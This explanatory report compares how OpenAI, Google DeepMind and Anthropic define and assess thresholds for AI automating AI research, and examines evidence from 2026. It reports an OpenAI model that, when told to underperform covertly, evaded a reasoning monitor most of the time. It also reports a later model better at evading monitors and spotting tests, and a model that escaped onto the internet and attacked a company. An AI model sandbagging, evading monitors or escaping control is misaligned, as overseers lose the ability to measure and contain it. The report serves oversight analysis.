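Neither indicator quite matches full automation. A company could fully automate its research without meeting either one if its AI worked only as well and as fast as its staff did in 2024. *AI 2027* gives its superhuman coder a progress multiplier of 5, even though people still choose the experiments at that stage. If that estimate is right, OpenAI could reach the lagging indicator while its researchers were still setting the direction. This second mismatch is welcome for safety purposes, because the dangers of very fast progress don't depend on whether a few people are still involved.

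To decide whether a model has reached High or Critical, OpenAI first runs automated tests. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached one of those levels. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can find that the model has reached the level, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

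### A model generation in four weeks

OpenAI gives the step from its reasoning model o1 to the next one, o3, as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. This implies that the same step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

The 20-week figure depends on which dates OpenAI counts. It released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025.

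| Start and end of the generation | Length | One-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| o1 preview to o3 announcement | 14 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Full o1 to o3 release | 19 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| o1 preview to o3 release | 31 weeks | 6.2 weeks |

The middle row is close to OpenAI's figure, but the framework doesn't specify the dates. OpenAI would also need a way to decide whether a later improvement was equivalent to the one from o1 to o3, such as points gained on a capabilities index.

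At the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a 20-week generation would take about 10 weeks. A company at that pace would have to speed up by another factor of 2.5 to reach OpenAI's indicator.

Requiring the pace to last for several months rules out lucky breaks, but it makes the warning very late. If "several" means three, OpenAI would complete about three model generations before it had to stop, which would have taken 15 months at the 2024 rate. The third model might be much riskier than the one that started the sequence.

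OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, and for work on safeguards to begin as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The leading indicator for Critical, a "superhuman research-scientist", should also appear before the lagging one. However, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI hasn't explained how such a system differs from the narrow superhuman performance that AI already has. This is a serious gap because an AI that proves theorems no mathematician has proved is superhuman at one part of research, and the framework doesn't specify in how many other parts an AI must be superhuman to qualify.

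### Five tests for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6 Astra below High in self-improvement. Three days later, it announced that it had reached its research intern goal. The two announcements are compatible because the High threshold is based on a mid-career engineer, which is a higher standard than an intern.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes five tests. The most realistic one uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below the indicative threshold. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold in its discussion of the result, so the shortfall could be anywhere from one bug to nine. For most of its biology tests, OpenAI does give the threshold and explains its basis, which is often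 the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

The other four tests cover narrower engineering skills:

- In KernelGen, the model writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
- In NanoGPT, it gets one graphics processor and tries to train a small language model in less time. The score is the share of the original training time it removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training about 3.6 times as fast.
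- In PostTrainBench Lite, it has five hours to improve a small open model with further training.
- In MLE-Bench Revised, it attempts 72 machine learning competition problems.

Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the bugs and on NanoGPT. OpenAI cautioned that success on NanoGPT doesn't show that a model could design and run a full-scale training run. PostTrainBench Lite gives a model full marks for matching a version that people have already trained to follow instructions. Beating that version by a wide margin earns nothing extra, so the test can't distinguish a competent engineer from the superhuman scientist in the Critical definition.

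All five tests measure capability, whereas High is defined by the model's impact on researchers' work. OpenAI has data closer to that definition, but whether its agents meet it depends on how the data are interpreted. In October, the agents finished under half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, a record that would not make an engineer highly performant. But if a fifth of the agents' 5.7 workdays per researcher per day was as useful as an engineer's time, each researcher had the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time engineer. Nobody has published an estimate of the actual fraction.

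A model could also hide its ability. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do badly on purpose and avoid detection. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught under 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model covertly underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so the result is evidence that it can hide its ability, but not that it is inclined to. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on a score that falls just below a threshold. The framework's remedy is to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability, which is difficult when a monitor misses most of the deliberate failures.

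### The first release at High

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it was releasing externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached High earlier. An unreleased model can speed up OpenAI's research just as much as a released one, and the framework covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

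Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and alignment checks, but he doubted that these would be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI's own findings partly support his doubts. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

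With High now reached, the next self-improvement threshold is Critical, which requires a halt. The GPT-6.2 card has sections on tests for Critical ability in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has only a section on tests for High and another headed "Additional informational assessments". OpenAI therefore appears to have no dedicated test for Critical self-improvement, the most consequential research-automation threshold in its framework.

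### A precedent for the halt

OpenAI may already have reached Critical in cybersecurity, where the framework also requires a halt. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe attack, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system.

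In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and in September it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored every internal use in which it had access to tools, and added alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use. It paused noncompliant work until that work met the requirements. It then released the model, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that only a group of testers would initially get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

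This is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but it also shows how short the halt can be. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the framework for never defining what would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI both writes that standard and judges whether it has met it. The commitment therefore does not guarantee that Critical self-improvement would stop OpenAI's research for months or years.

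The cybersecurity capability was also easier to demonstrate than self-improvement may be. Testers could watch GPT-6 Astra break into a current browser. This took 29 hours for a version without all the usual protections and another 12 for the official one. No similar two-day test would show that a model was a superhuman scientist.

### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has two thresholds for research automation, which it calls Critical Capability Levels.

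A model reaches the first threshold, machine learning research acceleration level 1, when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. The framework doesn't give a number for "substantially".

The second is automation level 1, which a model reaches when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" most naturally means whichever team one picks, so the model would have to handle the hardest jobs as well as the easiest. If it meant at least one team, the threshold would be much easier to meet.

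The cost condition can also delay the trigger. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year, including salaries and computing power, and an AI can do all the team's work for $100 million a year. The AI is too expensive to meet the definition. If its running costs fell by two-thirds each year, they would reach about $11 million after two years, close to the team's cost. In the meantime, a company or government willing to pay more could already use the AI in place of human researchers.

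Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold for each level. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the level before the next full assessment, so Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan. If the company judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

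In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The current version requires a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model, and again for later versions with material improvements. Google DeepMind also runs checks during development and may test more often if progress speeds up. Tying tests to releases suits research automation less well than public misuse, because the speed-up in research happens inside the company before any release.

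Google DeepMind may also use its own research progress as evidence. For biology or hacking, it has to assume that outsiders might try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up machine learning research, so its own experience is a reasonable guide. This argument is sensible, and actual progress is better evidence of pace than a benchmark score, but it also means that only Google has the best evidence on both levels.

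In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* found that the model had reached neither research level under the previous version of the framework. That finding is weak evidence about the acceleration level at the end of 2026. If Google's research has sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic's has, it would be hard to argue that the acceleration isn't substantial.

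Reaching either level would trigger security measures, and Google DeepMind would also have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would have to accept the safety case before any external release or high-risk internal use. Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommends less for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems of models and workflows, so a thief who took only the model would gain less. A thief who took a model at the automation level and had enough chips could soon build something far more powerful.

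METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both companies among eight whose policies include conditions for halting development plans. Google DeepMind's condition is now much weaker than OpenAI's. Its current framework requires only security for further development, not a safety case, and the company can accept less than the recommended level of security if it judges its existing security adequate.

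### Replacing staff or gaining speed

Google DeepMind's automation level is about replacing human labour, while its acceleration level and OpenAI's lagging indicator are about the pace of AI progress. Labour replacement and faster progress can each occur without the other.

In this invented example, a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. A generation now takes 20 weeks multiplied by the work it needs relative to 2024, divided by both the speed-up from AI and the speed-up from extra chips and staff.

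| Change since 2024 | Speed-up from AI | Speed-up from chips and staff | Relative work | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces every researcher at the same cost and speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| The company buys chips and hires people | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI helps, and the company also grows | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| AI helps a great deal, but progress gets harder | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The first company has reached Google DeepMind's automation level, but its progress has not sped up. It could probably speed up soon, because copying an AI is quicker than hiring a person. However, each copy would cost as much as the person it replaced and would use chips that are also needed for experiments.

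The second company has reached one generation every four weeks without help from AI. It shouldn't trigger either threshold, since OpenAI requires the model to cause the improvement and Google DeepMind requires the speed-up to result from using the model. The third company is harder to classify because AI alone would have cut the time only to eight weeks, but the company wouldn't have reached four without it. Neither framework includes a method for dividing the credit, and METR could only guess at the split for Anthropic.

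In the fourth case, AI makes research five times as productive, but the company does not meet OpenAI's indicator because the next generation takes twice as much work. A threshold based only on pace would not measure how much the company had come to depend on AI, and a breakthrough that made progress easier again could very quickly cut the time per generation to 4 weeks.

Using both measures, as Google DeepMind does, is therefore better than choosing one. OpenAI's High threshold partly overlaps with the acceleration level, but it gives an earlier warning because the extra help doesn't have to show up as faster progress.

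### Who checks the companies' judgement

The definitions are loose, so whether a model meets them depends a lot on who applies them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that, in the GPT-5.5 report, self-improvement was the only area OpenAI tracks that had no outside evaluators. Outside organisations had tested the model's biology and cybersecurity abilities. The same was true of the GPT-6 Astra report, in which all five self-improvement tests were OpenAI's own. The post argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies have a large commercial interest in continuing.

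OpenAI's framework allows for outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI also promises to publish its results and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where necessary. The thresholds are vague, and OpenAI's position is that test scores inform the decision but people have to weigh all the evidence. That is reasonable, since a rigid pass mark on 41 bugs would be a poor way to decide whether to halt a company's research. But greater reliance on judgement strengthens the case for involving outsiders in the decision.

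*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, makes a similar criticism. It calls the new version an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited. The section is a single paragraph and doesn't name the body that makes decisions, whereas OpenAI names its committee and explains who can overrule it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of measuring AI risk is still developing. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, the company aims to share information with governments where this would help.

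Both frameworks also allow weaker safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and conclude that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if other companies' models have similar abilities and no better protection. It says its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. A company could therefore acknowledge reaching one of these thresholds and still apply weaker safeguards than its framework first suggests.

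## Anthropic's threshold, and whether it was met in 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also has a threshold for research automation. On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met this threshold. A day earlier, it had published a safety report concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026) concluded in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the amendment reflects Anthropic's expectations for its future research, while the safety report assesses one model. Whether he is right depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic has changed four times since introducing it in 2024.

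### The wording from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog that records most of the changes.

| Version | In force from | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No research threshold |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: AI can fully automate entry-level AI research work. Upper level: AI can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
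| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, but explicitly about overall AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI could replace the whole research staff, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace that is plausibly due to AI and likely to increase further |

The 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help, but none for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic added one in 2024 because AI that speeds up AI development could create new risks faster than the company could evaluate them. It also thought that the ability to speed up AI development might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

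The March 2025 version used a different measure for each of its two levels. The lower level concerned replacing the work of a junior researcher, and the upper level concerned pace, measured by effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms.

Once a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them. At this level, the company worried more about the model sabotaging work inside the company than about someone stealing the model.

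The early versions were also stricter about what would happen if safeguards weren't ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

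### Why the entry-level threshold became hard to rule out

Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was still far enough from the threshold. That case is easy to make while a model fails tests of junior research work. Once the model passes them, the company has to argue that the job includes something the tests leave out and the model still can't do. Much of the evidence for that is the opinion of people who work with the model.

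Anthropic ran into this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic did some of the safety work without settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This gave the public something close to what the threshold would have required.

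Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single, much higher threshold. Anthropic dropped the lower level just as it was becoming unable to rule it out, which looks convenient, but it had already published its sabotage report, and the current policy covers the same danger under a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That threshold applies to systems that a company relies on heavily and gives wide access to, whether or not they could replace an employee.

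Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused for safety while others continued with weak protections. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

### What the current threshold requires

In version 3.0, compressing two years of progress into one could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Version 3.1 specified the second, which is much harder to reach. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a rough guess that if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast.

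In the July version, Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress, because the slowdown and AI's speedup could keep cancelling each other out. For example, if good ideas were running out, a company without AI might progress at half its old pace. If AI restored the old pace, it would have doubled the company's progress compared with having no AI, but the company would be moving no faster than before.

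Under the current text, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is for its models to become good enough to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that the company has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
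- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The third condition is close to a test of whether improvements compound. Burtsev's ratio addresses the same question, but nobody can yet measure the ratio well. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

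In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that achieves this in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

The example also shows that the threshold is demanding if the supply of chips grows no faster than before. If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient instead of three times. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, so the company has to triple its pace on algorithms to double its pace overall.

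### The August risk report

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has published periodic risk reports. In the first, from February 2026, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic published the second, its *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. It covered the company's released models and an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best Mythos model, and that the company didn't plan to release it but wasn't slowing development broadly.

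The report drew on test results, the company's use of AI and its pace of progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity angle, notes that the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show further improvement. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the commentary found noticeably less conviction behind the rating.

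According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. Like the invented laboratory's 90%, this share is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

Anthropic reported that its leading indicators, which change before the test scores of finished models do, pointed to an acceleration in progress of less than a factor of two. The company was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come from factors other than AI, but it believed that AI had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast.

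Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind. He found some of the new information alarming but credited Anthropic with disclosing things it didn't have to.

### The private version of the report

METR also read an unredacted version, in which Anthropic was less sure that it was below the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

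From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%. A reader of the public version could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was some way short of the threshold, when by its own figures it was almost exactly there.

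In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then. METR added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

These findings are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. A company should reach a good early-warning threshold while the danger is still low, so that it has time to prepare. Low assessed risk is therefore weak evidence that the company hasn't crossed the threshold.

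### What METR's estimate of a doubled pace rested on

Alongside the review, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but didn't try the unreleased models itself.

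The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it include models that Anthropic had never released. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) put the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15.

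The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so an improvement from 80% to 90% on a benchmark can count for more or less depending on how much harder METR assumes the remaining tasks to be. Changing that assumption gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models were also approaching the maximum score on more and more benchmarks.

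When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR based its overall judgement that the pace had doubled on more than the index, but not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

It also matters whether Anthropic's progress sped up permanently or jumped once. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 12. The score rises by 27 points that year, 1.8 times the usual amount, but by only 15 the next year. A jump like this wouldn't meet Anthropic's third condition, because it doesn't suggest further acceleration.

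METR thought the newest unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. dprkay accepted that a jump alone didn't fit the data, but found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fit quite well. On that reading, Anthropic had sped up a lot but had not doubled its pace.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, about 80% by its guess.

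The interviews show why the split is hard to estimate. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but could now try far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate figure for staff speed wouldn't show how much faster the company was progressing.

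AI was mostly helping researchers, not replacing them. METR reported that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

A change in the type of model could also explain some of the speed-up. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length improve about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline began in March 2024, before OpenAI released its first o1 reasoning model, so that baseline may be unusually slow. METR also noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025.

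### Who could check the evidence

Outsiders cannot judge these explanations for themselves because Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for implementing the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to know exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

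This argument is serious because publishing evidence that included techniques for speeding up AI research could accelerate the whole industry, which the threshold is supposed to guard against. It is less convincing for a summary figure such as 1.97, because knowing the figure would help a competitor very little in matching it.

METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it let METR use its models for free. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

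### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published on 6 November, she compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already met the condition for dramatic acceleration. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

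METR's central estimates support her on the comparison with Anthropic's past, but they use a different baseline from the policy's. The policy compares the current pace with the company's fastest sustained stretch, while METR compares it with the company's average over 19 months. If the fastest stretch was 20% above that average, a pace 1.9 times METR's baseline would be about 1.6 times the policy's. But staff already had some help from AI during those months, so a baseline without any AI might be slower, which would make the acceleration larger.

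The policy's other comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. Suppose the old pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2. The current pace is only about 1.7 times that, which is below the threshold of 2. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the company would need to move at about 2.7 times its old pace to meet the threshold. That is near the top of METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

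Anthropic may have meant double the pace that it would have predicted from past trends, rather than double the pace without AI. If the comparison is with having no AI, then AI is responsible for the doubling by definition, and the separate condition about its cause is redundant. Whether the threshold was met depends on which comparison Anthropic meant, and the policy's example of a 9-fold gain becoming 81-fold doesn't make that clear.

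### The prospectus and the system card

Anthropic warned investors in its original filing of 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In the second amendment, of 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had now met the threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

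In the Mythos 5.2 system card, published the day before, Anthropic judged that the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it didn't seem close to being able to replace the research staff.

METR had reached a similar view after testing the model in September. It found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR wrote these observations before finishing its assessment of the whole company, for which it had much more internal information.

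Suppose a company's index used to rise by 15 points a year. Last year it rose by 27 points, 1.8 times as fast. The company's unfinished models are doing so well that it expects a gain of 33 points next year, 2.2 times the old rate. The rate of progress up to its newest released model hasn't doubled, but the company can still meet the threshold because it expects a doubling. The policy only requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" the faster rate.

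This makes the threshold a better early warning, because a finished model's test scores reflect research done months earlier. A company that waited for those scores to confirm a faster trend would decide too late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators" of this kind.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can check even less. The amendment doesn't specify the future models, the expected acceleration or its timing, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen. If the forecasts prove wrong, nobody outside the company will know whether the determination was reasonable when Anthropic made it.

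It is also a little odd to apply the policy's second route, dramatic acceleration, to a single model, because it concerns the pace of progress across several models. The first route applies naturally to a single model, which can be capable of replacing the research staff. Dramatic acceleration happens to a company and depends on its researchers, chips and working methods as well as its latest model. The amendment fits the second route better than the system card does.

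### What changed in practice

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything, unlike OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires at least a temporary halt. The policy lists five measures that the company plans to take:

- It will complete ambitious research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched these by April 2026.
- It will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, whether by people or by AI.
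- It will test its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and partly by testing its own auditing methods.
- It will become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached the corresponding goal for its biological weapons safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early.
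- It will report on its progress and submit those reports to at least one independent outside reviewer.

The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them. It should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence of their own safety. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

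Two of Anthropic's commitments could still force a delay, and both depend on whether it has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close, because OpenAI has just rated a model High for self-improvement.

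The other commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their protections before continuing. It judges for itself whether either situation has arisen.

The policy's definition of a highly capable model leaves a gap. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and redacts information that a reader would need to assess the risk. But the company met the threshold because of models it expects to build, and it has judged that Mythos 5.2 isn't one of them. Read literally, the rule might therefore not apply to the next report. The last planned measure on the list provides for outside review anyway, so Anthropic would have to depart from its plan to use the gap.

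Critics of the rewrite can fairly point out that, under an earlier version of the policy, this kind of acceleration would have required Anthropic to put safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone might have given the lead to less careful companies, and that version 3.1 explicitly allows it to pause whenever it sees fit.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause limits the harm that customers could do with those models, but it doesn't necessarily slow Anthropic's research, because its staff can benefit from models it hasn't released.

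The chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had already contrasted his earlier calls for a slowdown with METR's finding that his own company was speeding up. He would reply that this is why the limits have to apply to every company.

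In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow. It updated the policy's web page on 2 December but still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). The policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

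## Levels based on AI's control over its own improvement

Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast AI progresses and whether models could replace its staff, so the company could cross it while people still made every important research decision. Other schemes rank systems by who makes the decisions. A system moves up a level when people let it make another decision, such as what to fix next or how to test the fix.

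### The roadmap's five levels

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap for AI that directs its own improvement and eventually builds its successors. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers see such AI partly as a way to contain the rising cost of AI development. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) summarise the roadmap's levels. The examples below, about a model that is weak at mathematics, are invented.

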